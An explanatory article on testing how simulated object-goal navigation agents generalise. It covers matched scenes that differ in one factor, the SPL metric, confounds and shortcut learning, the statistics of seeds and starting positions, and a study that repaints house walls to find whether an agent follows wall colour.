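# Isolating a single factor in generalisation tests of simulated agents

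## Why a drop in test performance is hard to explain

A generalisation test measures how well a trained agent performs in scenes it did not meet in training. For example, a simulated robot trained to find fridges might reach the fridge in 80 of 100 attempts in its training houses, but in only 40 of 100 in new houses with different wall colours, furniture and floor plans. The agent evidently relied on something about the training houses, but these results do not show what. It may have been the colour of the kitchen walls, the look of one model of fridge, or routes that happened to work in the old floor plans.

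To find the cause of a drop in test performance, researchers build training and test scenes that are identical except for one property, and run the same agent in both. A property that an experimenter can change separately is a factor, and scenes that differ in only one factor are matched scenes. This is ordinary experimental control, but it takes work because a simulated house has many properties and the usual ways of producing test houses change most of them together.

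### How an agent learns to find a fridge

The agent's behaviour comes from a policy, a function that takes in the camera image and returns a probability for each available action. Here the policy is a neural network, which reinforcement learning adjusts by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher totals more probable. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, gave their agent 10 points for reaching the target object, subtracted 0.01 at every step, and added a small amount whenever the agent came closer to the target than it had been before in that attempt. This reward doesn't depend on what the target looks like, so an agent looking for a fridge earns the same points whichever visual cues lead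 it there.

Learning of this kind requires millions of steps, which would take a physical robot years, so researchers train agents in simulators. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most common. Its first version contained 120 rooms (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms) that artists modelled from reference photographs. The agent is a capsule 1.8 metres tall that responds to discrete commands such as "move ahead" or "rotate right". After each command, the simulator's game engine returns a camera image and a record of the state of the objects in the room. That record lets a program score every attempt and gives the experimenter a full list of what the scene contained, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

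Many agents use a pretrained image encoder, a network that has already learned from a large collection of pictures to turn an image into numbers that describe its content. If the encoder is frozen, reinforcement learning trains only the layers after it. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent built on CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million images paired with captions. CLIP turns each camera image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers per cell. Trainable layers compress the grid, combine it with a code for the target object and pass the result to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. A final layer produces a score for each action.

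In RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments, this agent found its target in 47% of test episodes. A comparison agent, whose encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, found it in 34%. The agents differed in their encoders' pretraining but were tested in the same apartments, so the 13-point difference plausibly comes from the pretraining. The experiment was not designed to explain why the better agent still failed in more than half of the episodes. Freezing the encoder does not prevent the agent from relying on irrelevant details. If the encoder's output includes information about wall colour, the trainable layers can learn to use it.

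### Object-goal navigation and its scores

The fridge task is an example of object-goal navigation, or ObjectNav. The agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar home, receives the name of an object category and must go to any object of that category. It usually has six actions: move ahead (typically 0.25 metres), turn left, turn right, tilt the camera up, tilt it down, and stop.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) counts an attempt, or episode, as a success if the agent issues the stop command itself, stands somewhere its body fits within a set distance of the object (1 metre is suggested to begin with), and has the object in view. In a more lenient version, the agent need only be able to see the object by turning. The stop command goes back to *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which proposed it so that agents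 would not get credit for stumbling upon the goal without recognising it.

The success rate is the share of episodes that meet these conditions. It ignores how far the agent wandered, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second score, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}, \qquad q_i = S_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $q_i$ is the score of episode $i$, $S_i$ is 1 if that episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the shortest route to the nearest fridge is 6 metres, and the agent walks 10 metres before stopping correctly in front of it. The episode scores 1 × 6/10 = 0.6. If the agent had stopped just outside the permitted distance, the episode would have scored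 0, the same as if the agent had never moved.

An average SPL is ambiguous. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent scores 0.5 if it takes the shortest route in half of the episodes and fails in the rest, and also if it succeeds every time but travels twice as far as necessary. Researchers therefore usually report the success rate alongside SPL.

Batra and colleagues warn against comparing SPL between sets of episodes whose shortest paths differ much in length, because longer paths leave more room for detours. This affects generalisation tests that change the floor plan, but not those that only repaint the walls. In the edited houses of *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), swapping objects altered the distance to the goal, while changes to surfaces, lighting, sky and clutter left it the same. Success rates are also hard to compare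 when tests permit different distances from the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold for the tasks it covers, three times the distance suggested for ObjectNav.

### Gaps, confounds and shortcuts

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the generalisation gap as performance in the training scenes minus performance in the test scenes. The fridge agent's gap is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. They advise reading the gap alongside test performance, because an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap of about zero, and the test scenes may be harder than the training scenes.

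The gap measures the effect of a distribution shift, which is any difference between the scenes an agent was trained in and those it is tested in. When the shift involves several factors, each is a confound for the others: it changes together with the factor under study and could also explain the result. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, retell a laboratory story about rats that learned their way through a maze apparently by telling apart subtle differences in wall colour, which was odd, given how poor their colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. Colour and odour had changed together, and once the experimenters controlled for odour the remarkable colour vision disappeared. (The story rests on a personal communication, not on a published experiment, but it is a clear case of the problem.)

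The rats had found a shortcut, a decision rule that works in training because of an accidental regularity and fails when that regularity is broken. Geirhos and colleagues also produced a shortcut on purpose by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves.

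At least three rules fit those training pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures of the same sort cannot show which rule the network uses, because all three give the right answer. A test that breaks only the link between position and the right answer can show whether the network relies on position. If the test had also changed the sizes of the shapes, either wrong rule could have explained a drop, and the experimenters would have learned only that the network was not going by shape.

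Houses contain many such regularities. Hoftijzer and colleagues give the example of training houses in which every kitchen has a tiled floor. An agent may then learn that fridges stand near tiles, when the useful lesson was that fridges stand in kitchens. Both correlations raise the reward. Which one counts as the shortcut depends on what the designer wanted the agent to learn, and the training data don't include that information.

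### Tests that change everything at once

An obvious response is to train in more houses, so that accidental regularities average out. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) made this practical with a program that generates whole houses for AI2-THOR. The program takes a request such as "one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room", draws an outline, divides it into rooms, and adds doors and lighting. It then furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 assets (3D models of objects) in 108 categories. It chooses wall surfaces from 40 plain colours and 122 textures, and floor surfaces from 55 materials. The program produced 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation.

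The ProcTHOR team trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of these houses until each agent succeeded in 80% of training episodes, then tested them in homes from other sources. The table gives the success rates for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Training houses | Success in training | ArchitecTHOR (ten artist-designed houses) | AI2-THOR's original rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 11.3% | 28.7% |
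| 10,000 | 80% | 27.0% | 64.9% |

More houses helped a great deal, but a gap of 53 points remains on ArchitecTHOR. Deitke and colleagues note that the outside environments differ from ProcTHOR's houses in appearance, layout and the objects they contain. Any of these differences could account for most of the gap. The improvement is just as hard to attribute, because 10,000 houses offer more variety than 10 in every factor at once.

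A stricter test does not remove the ambiguity. RoboTHOR, the set of apartments in which the CLIP agent scored 47%, has an official split that its designers made deliberately demanding. Deitke, Han and colleagues (2020), in *RoboTHOR*, divided 89 apartments into three groups: 75 for training and routine validation (60 and 15), four for a development test and ten for the final test. The groups use 15, 2 and 5 arrangements of interior walls respectively. No wall arrangement and no individual object model appears in more than one group, although the rule does not separate the 60 training apartments from the 15 that accompany them. (In the rules of the 2020 RoboTHOR challenge, "validation" can also mean the four development apartments, which the designers built as physical rooms along with the final ten.)

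This design is a sensible way to judge whether an agent is any good, because memorising floor plans or the look of one particular television doesn't help the agent in the test. But when an agent fails to find the television in a test apartment, the walls, furniture and television are all unfamiliar, so the failure doesn't show which of them it handled badly.

Longer paths to the target can also lower performance. In its first experiments, the RoboTHOR team trained an agent to find a television and tested it in simulations of two of the development apartments. The agent succeeded in 55% of episodes with short paths to the target, 29% with medium paths and about 1% with long ones. A test apartment whose rooms lie further apart could therefore lower the success rate even if the agent recognised everything in it.

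AI2-THOR, RoboTHOR and ProcTHOR are still in use. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) evaluates a navigation system in all three and presents them as complementary settings that vary in scene structure and object arrangement. Such tests can show that a system works in a range of places, but they are much weaker evidence about why it fails in one of them.

### One drop, two causes

Suppose two agents each find the fridge in 80% of episodes in their training houses and in 40% of episodes in new houses. The new houses differ from the old ones only in wall colour and layout, and someone has also tested both agents in the two mixed conditions, new colour with old layout and old colour with new layout.

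| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A**, old wall colours | 80% | 78% |
| **Agent A**, new wall colours | 42% | 40% |
| **Agent B**, old wall colours | 80% | 42% |
| **Agent B**, new wall colours | 78% | 40% |

Agent A depends on wall colour. Its score falls by 38 points when only the paint changes and by 2 when only the layout changes. Agent B has the opposite weakness. A conventional test can't distinguish them, because both score 80% in the training houses and 40% in new ones. Training in houses with randomly coloured walls would probably help A but do little for B, which needs to train on more floor plans.

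Researchers have to build the mixed conditions themselves, because a fresh sample of houses will almost never include an old floor plan with only the paint changed. Kirk and colleagues object for this reason to test environments that let the experimenter control only a random seed, the number that determines everything the generator produces. A new seed changes the walls, rooms and furniture together, and the experimenter can vary only how many seeds the agent trains on. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that also let the researcher set individual factors.

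ProcTHOR lets an experimenter change one feature of a house and keep the rest, because it stores each house as a structured text file that AI2-THOR reads when it loads the scene. The experimenter can replace a red sofa with a black one, or repaint a kitchen, without changing the floor plan. Hoftijzer and colleagues used this to build houses that differ only in wall colour.

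## What follows when only one factor differs

If a trained agent finds the fridge less often after the house is repainted, and nothing else has changed, the paint must be responsible. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *KAGE-Bench*. Their benchmark is a two-dimensional platform game in which an experimenter can change the background, the lighting or the look of the characters while the physics and the scoring stay the same. The theorem shows what must be held constant in a single-factor test, which compares the same agent before and after exactly one change.

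### The task and its images

The argument separates what happens in a scene from what the camera shows of it. It needs four definitions:

- The hidden state $s$ contains everything that affects what can happen next or how the agent scores. In the fridge task, this includes the agent's position and heading, the positions of the objects and the number of steps left. The state is hidden because the agent receives only an image.
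- The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- The reward $r(s, a)$ is the number of points the agent earns for action $a$ in state $s$.
- The rendering rule $O_v(o \mid s)$ gives the probability that the camera returns image $o$ in state $s$ under visual setting $v$, such as yellow walls. Often each state has just one image, but sensor noise or flickering light can produce several.

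The control problem consists of the states, the actions, the transition rule, the reward and the probabilities of the starting states. Cherepanov and colleagues leave wall colour out of the state because it affects neither movement nor reward.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any appearance that stays fixed during an episode as part of the starting state, and reserves the observation mechanism for things like the camera's position or noise. Under this definition, repainting a wall changes the starting state. The agent behaves the same under either definition, but a paper that reports robustness to "observation shifts" may not have tested repainted walls.

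### From images to states

Take an agent without memory, whose policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action from the current image alone. In state $s$, the camera returns image $o$ with probability $O_v(o \mid s)$, and the agent then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. Adding up over all possible images gives the induced state policy, the agent's effective behaviour in each state:

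$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \sum_o O_v(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o)$$

Now consider a whole episode. If $\rho(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, a particular sequence of states, images and actions has probability

$$\rho(s_0) \prod_t O_v(o_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each image $o_t$ appears in only two factors: the probability that the camera returns it and the probability of the action that follows. Summing over all images the camera might have returned at step $t$ therefore replaces those two factors with $\pi_v(a_t \mid s_t)$:

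$$\rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_v(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the same states and actions for an agent that reads the state directly and acts by $\pi_v$. The total reward depends only on states and actions, so its expected value, $J$, is the same for both agents. For a training setting $v$ and a test setting $w$, it follows that

$$J(\pi; v) - J(\pi; w) = J(\pi_v) - J(\pi_w)$$

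The left side is the generalisation gap, and the right side compares two ways of acting in the same control problem. Differences in physics, rewards or starting positions therefore cannot explain the gap. The same reasoning applies to the success rate, the distance travelled and any other score that depends only on states and actions.

The theorem concerns one fixed policy, but each gap that Cherepanov and colleagues report may involve two versions of an agent. For each training run, they take the best score in the training setting and the best score in the test setting, which may come from different points in training. The reported gap therefore cannot be larger than the gap for the version that scored best in the training setting, and it may be smaller.

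### An example with two states

Suppose an agent starts at the kitchen doorway. It must move once, to the fridge, and then stop. The episode fails if the agent stops at the doorway or walks past the fridge.

In training, the walls are yellow. The agent moves with probability 0.9 when it receives the doorway image and stops with probability 0.9 when it receives the fridge image, so it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes.

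In the test, the walls are white, and the agent still moves from the doorway with probability 0.9. At the fridge, half the images are clear and half have glare from the white wall. The agent stops with probability 0.6 on a clear image and 0.2 on one with glare, so its induced probability of stopping is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

| | Yellow walls | White walls |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving at the doorway | 0.9 | 0.9 |
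| Probability of stopping at the fridge | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Success rate | 81% | 36% |

The gap is 45 points, and the induced policies show where it arises: the agent reaches the fridge as often as before but fails to stop there.

A gap of zero would not have shown that the agent ignores paint. If the white walls had raised the probability of moving to 1 and lowered the probability of stopping to 0.81, the success rate would still have been 81%. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* similarly warns that, in its own tests in matched houses, unchanged success does not mean that the agent's internal representation of the scene is unchanged.

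### Agents with memory

The agents in KAGE-Bench's main experiments act on a single image, but many navigation agents have memory. The CLIP agent described earlier carries a memory from step to step, as does DreamerV3, one of the agents tested in the matched houses. TD-MPC2, also tested there, receives the last three images. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions.

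If the agent has memory, an image from the first step can still affect its action at the tenth, so we can no longer sum over the images at each step separately. Summing over whole sequences of images instead gives a state policy that depends on the history of states and actions. The control problem is still the same under both visual settings, so the gap still comes from the rendering, provided that the memory resets at the start of each episode. But a single list of action probabilities per state no longer describes the agent. For example, it may stop reliably at the fridge if it came in past a plain wall, but unreliably if it came in past a bright window.

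A moving background can have the same effect even on an agent without memory. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) allows visual factors to change according to their own rule, so successive images are linked through the background as well as the state.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the original does. The two earn the same expected total reward, so a gap in expected total reward between two policies with memory can still be treated as a difference between two memoryless state policies.

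An agent that uses its history and its memoryless counterpart can still produce quite different episodes. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent in a single state repeats one action a fixed number of times and then quits. If it repeats the action three times, every episode lasts four steps. The memoryless counterpart quits with probability 1/4 at each step, so its episodes also last four steps on average. With a limit of four steps, the original agent always finishes in time, but its counterpart does so in only 68% of episodes. Unless the state includes a step count, evaluating success within a time limit requires the description with history.

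### Object swaps

Replacing one fridge model with another can change more than the image. A wider fridge may block a step that was possible before, which changes the transition rule. If the agent succeeds by coming within a set distance of the fridge, a new shape may also change where it earns its reward. The gap in performance between the two fridges then reflects differences in both appearance and geometry.

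Even in the matched houses, it was hard to change one factor without changing another. Every altered house had to pass three checks in the simulator: the agent could reach the same floor positions, it could reach every starting position, and the house held the same number of goal objects. The researchers swapped a goal object only for a replacement with the same footprint. Even so, the swaps changed the shortest path to the object's surface by up to 0.49 metres, about two forward moves.

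In the house with that largest change, one agent's success rate fell from 94% to 33% while TD-MPC2 stayed at 99%. The task was still solvable, so geometry is unlikely to explain most of the drop. It may have contributed a little, since an agent with a worse policy might be more sensitive to a difference of half a metre.

### A ceiling for the changed scene

Suppose the experimenter switches off the lights instead of repainting. The agent fails, and the theorem correctly implies that rendering caused the gap. But any agent that depends on its camera would fail in the dark, so the gap is not evidence of a shortcut.

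*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* assumes that every image uniquely determines the hidden state. This is rarely true in a house, because walls hide most of the rooms. In a fair test, the changed images must contain as much useful information as the original ones.

A second agent can help to check this. The experimenter trains it in the changed scene, with the same method and the same amount of practice, and uses its score there as a ceiling: an estimate of how well an agent of this kind could do. Write $J_{AB}$ for the score of an agent trained in scene $A$ and tested in scene $B$. The gap then splits into two parts:

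$$J_{AA} - J_{AB} = \underbrace{(J_{AA} - J_{BB})}_{\text{extra difficulty}} + \underbrace{(J_{BB} - J_{AB})}_{\text{training mismatch}}$$

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 40% when the scene is repainted. If a second agent trained with the new paint reaches 76% in the repainted scene, 4 points of the drop come from the new scene being harder and the other 36 come from the first agent having trained with the old paint. If the second agent reaches only 44%, 36 points come from the harder scene and 4 from the first agent's training.

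In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), some robot-arm agents that had trained under randomly varied visuals, without readings of their own joint positions, did worse under the simulator's plain standard visuals. Agents trained under the standard visuals were almost perfect there, so the drop came from the mismatch between training and test visuals, even though the test images were simpler.

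The estimated ceiling can be too low, because the second agent may have learned badly. Any agent that does better in the changed scene raises the estimate. In KAGE-Bench's scenes with seven decoys that look like the agent's own character, the standard agent succeeded in 6% of episodes, but one trained with artificial colour changes succeeded in 34%, so the ceiling is at least 34%. Training in the test conditions is also not always the best preparation. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) reports "unexpected gains from distribution shifts in the transition function" in tests that include agents trained without noise and tested with it. Those tests change the transition rule rather than the rendering, but the same caution applies to any ceiling of this kind.

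### Dependence, choice of cue and cause

Even a large training mismatch does not show why the agent failed. Suppose the experimenter paints every kitchen in the training houses red. The red paint is a planted cue, a feature deliberately made predictive of the goal. This raises three questions, each needing its own experiment.

Repainting the kitchen's red walls white and running the same agent again shows whether its behaviour depends on the paint. A drop in performance shows that it does, but not what the agent uses the paint for. The agent might take red walls as a sign of a fridge, or use them as a landmark to work out where it is.

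Finding out whether the agent follows the paint or the fridge requires a conflict test, in which two cues that agreed in training point to different places. The experimenter paints a bedroom red, leaves the fridge in a white kitchen, and records where the agent goes. Failure in an all-white house does not show that the agent would prefer a red bedroom, because it might, for example, just wander.

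To find out whether the red kitchens in training caused the dependence, the experimenter has to train more agents in houses where red is equally common in every room, and give them the same tests. If the new agents fail in white kitchens as often as the original ones did, the planted cue was not the cause. The cause may instead be that a white fridge is hard to make out against a white wall, or that the pretrained image encoder handles white rooms badly.

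### Effects that do not add up

When several factors change together, their separate effects need not add up. The following success rates are invented:

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old wall colours | 80% | 70% |
| New wall colours | 60% | 20% |

New colours alone lower performance by 20 points, and a new layout alone lowers it by 10. If these effects added up, both changes together would lower it by 30 points, but they lower it by 60. The interaction is the effect of both changes together minus the sum of their separate effects, here −60 − (−30) = −30 points. An agent that can find its way by either colour or layout, but gets lost when both change, would produce results like these.

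The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the settings of the other factors. For colour, this is the average of −20 points (in the old layout) and −50 (in the new one), or −35 points. For layout, it is the average of −10 and −40, or −25 points. A test that changes only colour in the old layout measures just the −20 points and would understate how much colour matters in the new layout. In the matched ProcTHOR houses too, the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, and is larger for some agents and smaller for others.

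An interaction in success rates doesn't prove that the agent combines the two factors. For example, an agent that always succeeds in its training house might go to the wrong room half of the time when the paint is new, and independently stop too early half of the time when the layout is new. Its success rate would be 50% with either change alone and 25% with both. The separate losses add up to 100 points and the joint loss is 75, so the interaction is +25 points even though neither error affects the other.

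### How many conditions to test

A one-at-a-time design returns to the original scene before each new change. A cumulative design keeps every change and adds the next on top. A full factorial design tests every combination. If each factor has just an old and a new setting, they need the following numbers of conditions:

| Design | Conditions for $k$ factors | For six factors | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
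| One at a time | $k + 1$ | 7 | Each change alone, starting from the original scene |
| Cumulative | $k + 1$ | 7 | Each change on top of the earlier ones |
| Full factorial | $2^k$ | 64 | All main effects and interactions |

With three settings for each of six factors, the full factorial design grows to 729 conditions and the one-at-a-time design to only 13. An obvious compromise is to add one scene with all the changes to the one-at-a-time design, which shows whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects and takes only one extra condition. Another is to add every pair of changes, which shows which pairs interact and takes 22 conditions in total for six factors with two settings each.

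The weakness of a cumulative design is that the result depends on the order of the changes. In the invented table, changing colour reduces performance by 20 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes after the layout change. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* deals with this by running two orders, one that starts with the surface materials and one that ends with them, and by also testing each change alone.

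Adding test conditions takes fairly little compute, because the same trained agents can be tested in all of them. Varying factors in training takes far more, because every combination needs new agents. KAGE-Bench's 340 training runs took about 500 hours on graphics processors, even though the game was simple.

### Starting positions and training seeds

Some starting positions are harder than others, so a fair comparison uses the same ones before and after the change. The matched houses each have 25 fixed starting positions and headings. Suppose an agent succeeds from 20 of 25 starts before a repaint and from 10 after it, and those 10 are all among the original 20. The drop is 40 points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the analysis pairs the results from each start. With two independent sets of 25 starts, the standard error would be about 13 points, and reducing it to 10 would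 take 42 starts per condition.

Images can look similar overall in two conditions even when more than one factor differs, so comparing the images isn't enough. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left side of a scene in 70% of episodes, with a camera that shows the true side. In a second condition, the agent starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, and the camera mirrors the scene. The first image shows "left" in 70% of episodes in both conditions, although the starts and the rendering have both changed. Their taxonomy also includes the way the policy runs, which is easy to forget. The same trained network can choose different actions at a lower numerical precision.

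Fixed starts make the comparison precise for one trained agent, but a claim about a training method needs several agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat and a fully specified learning algorithm to its subspecies. Running one rat through a maze many times would not be enough to describe the subspecies. The training seed, a random number, sets an agent's initial weights and its sequence of training scenes. Agents trained by the same algorithm with different seeds therefore start differently and gather different experience.

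In the matched houses, the standard agent succeeded in 59% of episodes after a change of surface materials. This is an average over 25 training runs (five seeds in each of five houses) with 25 starts each. Treating all 625 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points. Treating the five seed averages as the sample gives a standard error of about 5 points, because their standard deviation is 11 points. In one set of experiments, *PAVE* (2026), a paper on robot policies, tests three training seeds on 100 trials each and likewise treats the sample size as three, not 300.

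If the seed averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either side of the mean with only three seeds, and about 7 points with ten. Even ten seeds can mislead if failures are rare but severe. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of the agents from one popular algorithm did very badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these agents, which would make the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain how to choose the number of seeds based on the acceptable risks of declaring a false difference and of missing a real one.

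Each of the five matched houses has only one repainted version. More seeds would give a better estimate of the effect of those five repaints, but would not show how well that effect generalises to other colours or houses.

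## Houses made identical except for wall colour

Hoftijzer and colleagues repainted each test house in many colour schemes to find out whether an agent that finds fridges in red kitchens is looking for a kitchen or for something red. The study, which grew out of Hoftijzer's 2023 master's thesis, is the clearest early statement of the matched-scene method in object-goal navigation. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, cite the study and apply the same design to a simulated robot arm, linking camera viewpoint to object position in the training data. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* does not cite the study but extends the design to six visual factors.

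### Five controls

Deitke and colleagues used ProcTHOR to generate houses with one to ten rooms and varied materials, furniture, windows, paintings and lighting. Hoftijzer and colleagues removed most of this variety in five steps, each of which rules out an alternative explanation for a success or failure.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Every house has three rooms: a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room | The agent failed because it had more rooms to search |
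| Every house contains exactly one object of each target type, in the room where it belongs | The agent succeeded by luck, because the house had two fridges or a spare television in the bedroom |
| Each object type has a single asset, so all fridges look alike, and so do all doors | The agent failed to recognise an unfamiliar fridge |
| Each room type has fixed materials, so all kitchens have the same floor and ceiling | The agent followed the floor tiles, or new tiles confused it |
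| The houses have no windows or wall decorations | The agent used a window or a painting as a landmark |

There are nine target types, three for each room. The kitchen has a fridge, a kettle and an apple, the living room has a sofa, a television and a newspaper, and the bedroom has a bed, a dresser and an alarm clock. Hoftijzer and colleagues chose objects that are common in ProcTHOR's houses, clearly belong to one room and differ in size. An agent can see a fridge from across the room but may have to come close to see an apple, so a clue to the right room is more useful when the target is small. To get exactly one of each target, they selected houses with at least one of every target in the right room and removed the extras by hand.

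In all 20 training houses, kitchens have red walls, bedrooms have green walls and living rooms have blue walls. Wall colour is the planted cue. An agent looking for a fridge, a kettle or an apple can always find it by going to the red room.

The comparison between colour schemes does not strictly need all five controls, because repainting a house leaves its furniture where it was, however varied that furniture is. Even an uncontrolled factor, such as odd lighting in a test house, should be present both before and after the repaint.

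The controls on appearance also keep unfamiliar furniture out of the test houses, where it would lower performance even if the wall colour stayed the same. In training, they limit what the agent can learn. If every kitchen had a different floor but most had a window over the sink, the agent might learn to look for the window, and changing the wall colour would then reveal little.

Hoftijzer and colleagues write that all kitchens have identical floors, but they don't say whether bedrooms have the same floor as kitchens. If the floors differ, they are a second perfect clue to the room, and repainting the walls doesn't remove it. A large drop in performance would then be more striking, because the agent would have ignored a clue that still worked.

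### One fridge search in the repainted houses

The test uses five layouts that the agent did not meet in training, so it cannot succeed by remembering where the fridge was. An unfamiliar layout can itself lower performance, so a zero-change reference condition keeps the training colours in the new houses. The other three conditions use the same layouts with one, two or three rooms repainted. The reference score already includes the effect of the new layouts, so any further drop comes from the change in colour.

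The repaints use only red, green and blue, which the agent has already seen on walls, so only the pairing of colour and room is new. If the experimenters had painted the kitchen yellow, the agent might have failed only because it had never seen a yellow wall.

The wall colour changes first in the room that contains the target, then in one or both of the other rooms. Several rooms may end up the same colour. The table shows some of the possible colour schemes for a search for the fridge, and the last column gives the expected behaviour of an agent that looks only for red walls.

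| Rooms repainted | Kitchen | Bedroom | Living room | An agent looking for red walls would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | green | blue | enter the kitchen |
| One | green | green | blue | find no red room |
| Two, nondeceptive | green | blue | blue | find no red room |
| Two, deceptive | green | red | blue | enter the bedroom |
| Three, nondeceptive | green | blue | green | find no red room |
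| Three, deceptive | green | red | green | enter the bedroom |

A deceptive scheme moves the target room's training colour to another room. This makes it a conflict test, because the wall colour points to one room and the fridge is in another. A nondeceptive scheme leaves that colour out of the house, so it only removes the colour cue.

The share of deceptive schemes rises with the number of rooms repainted. With one change, the scheme is never deceptive, because the other two rooms keep their own colours. Each repainted room can take either of two new colours, so two changes give eight schemes if either of the other rooms can be the second to change, and four of these are deceptive. Three changes also give eight schemes, of which six are deceptive. An average over all schemes could therefore fall as more rooms are repainted, even if the number of repainted rooms had no effect of its own.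 Hoftijzer and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting deceptive and nondeceptive schemes separately.

Each of the four conditions has 1,080 episodes, split evenly among the layouts, colour schemes and targets. The reference condition has 216 episodes per house, or 24 for each target. With one change, each target has two colour schemes, so it has 12 episodes with each scheme in each house.

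### How much performance the paint cost

Khandelwal and colleagues built the agent on a frozen CLIP image encoder, in two variants. Hoftijzer and colleagues used the closed-world variant, which assumes a fixed list of target types, for their main test because it does better when the list is fixed.

The closed-world agent succeeded in 68% of episodes with the training colours, but in only 30% when the target's room alone was repainted. Its SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 0.39 to 0.13. The averages for two and three changes were lower still.

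If the 1,080 episodes in each condition count as independent, the standard error of the 38-point difference is about 2 points, so luck in the sampling of episodes cannot explain it. The agent also took less direct routes when it did succeed. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes, which fell from about 0.57 to 0.43. (The successful episodes in the two conditions aren't the same ones, so this is only a rough comparison.)

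A colour that made every room harder to search would lower the average over all nine targets by about the same amount in the reference condition and after one change, so it could not explain the difference between them. In both conditions, a third of the targets are in red rooms, a third in green and a third in blue. This holds after one change because each room type takes each of the other two colours equally often. A particular combination of object and colour could still matter, such as an alarm clock that is difficult to see against a red wall, but such combinations seem unlikely to account for 38 points.

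Deceptive colour schemes hurt performance the most. They lowered the success rate and SPL more than even several nondeceptive changes did, and left the agent further from its target at the end of the episode.

The fall from 68% to 30% in the one-change houses shows that the agent depends on the colour of the target's room. Deceptive changes, which Hoftijzer and colleagues conclude are the "root cause" of the poor generalisation, can't explain this fall because none of these houses is deceptive. The evidence that the agent follows the colour to the wrong room comes from the houses with two and three changes.

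### Why the failed searches were short

An episode ends when the agent issues its stop command or reaches 500 steps. A failed episode can therefore be long if the agent searches everywhere without success, or short if it stops in the wrong place. Hoftijzer and colleagues found that episodes were shorter under deceptive schemes than under nondeceptive ones, even though the agent succeeded less often.

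An agent that follows wall colour would produce this pattern. When it is looking for the fridge and the bedroom is red, it goes straight to the bedroom, searches there and gives up. When no room is red, it keeps exploring. If the repaint had only made the images confusing, the agent would have no reason to stop sooner in houses with a red bedroom. Fewer successes would be more likely to lengthen the average episode, since successful searches often end early.

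The example routes fit this account. In one set, the agent was looking for a bed, which in training was always in a green room. When the house had no green room, the agent explored widely and failed. When the living room was green, it went there, stopped when the sofa came into view, and never searched the bedroom. Stopping at the sofa suggests that the agent uses the look of objects to some extent, but that it treated a large piece of furniture in a green room as close enough to a bed.

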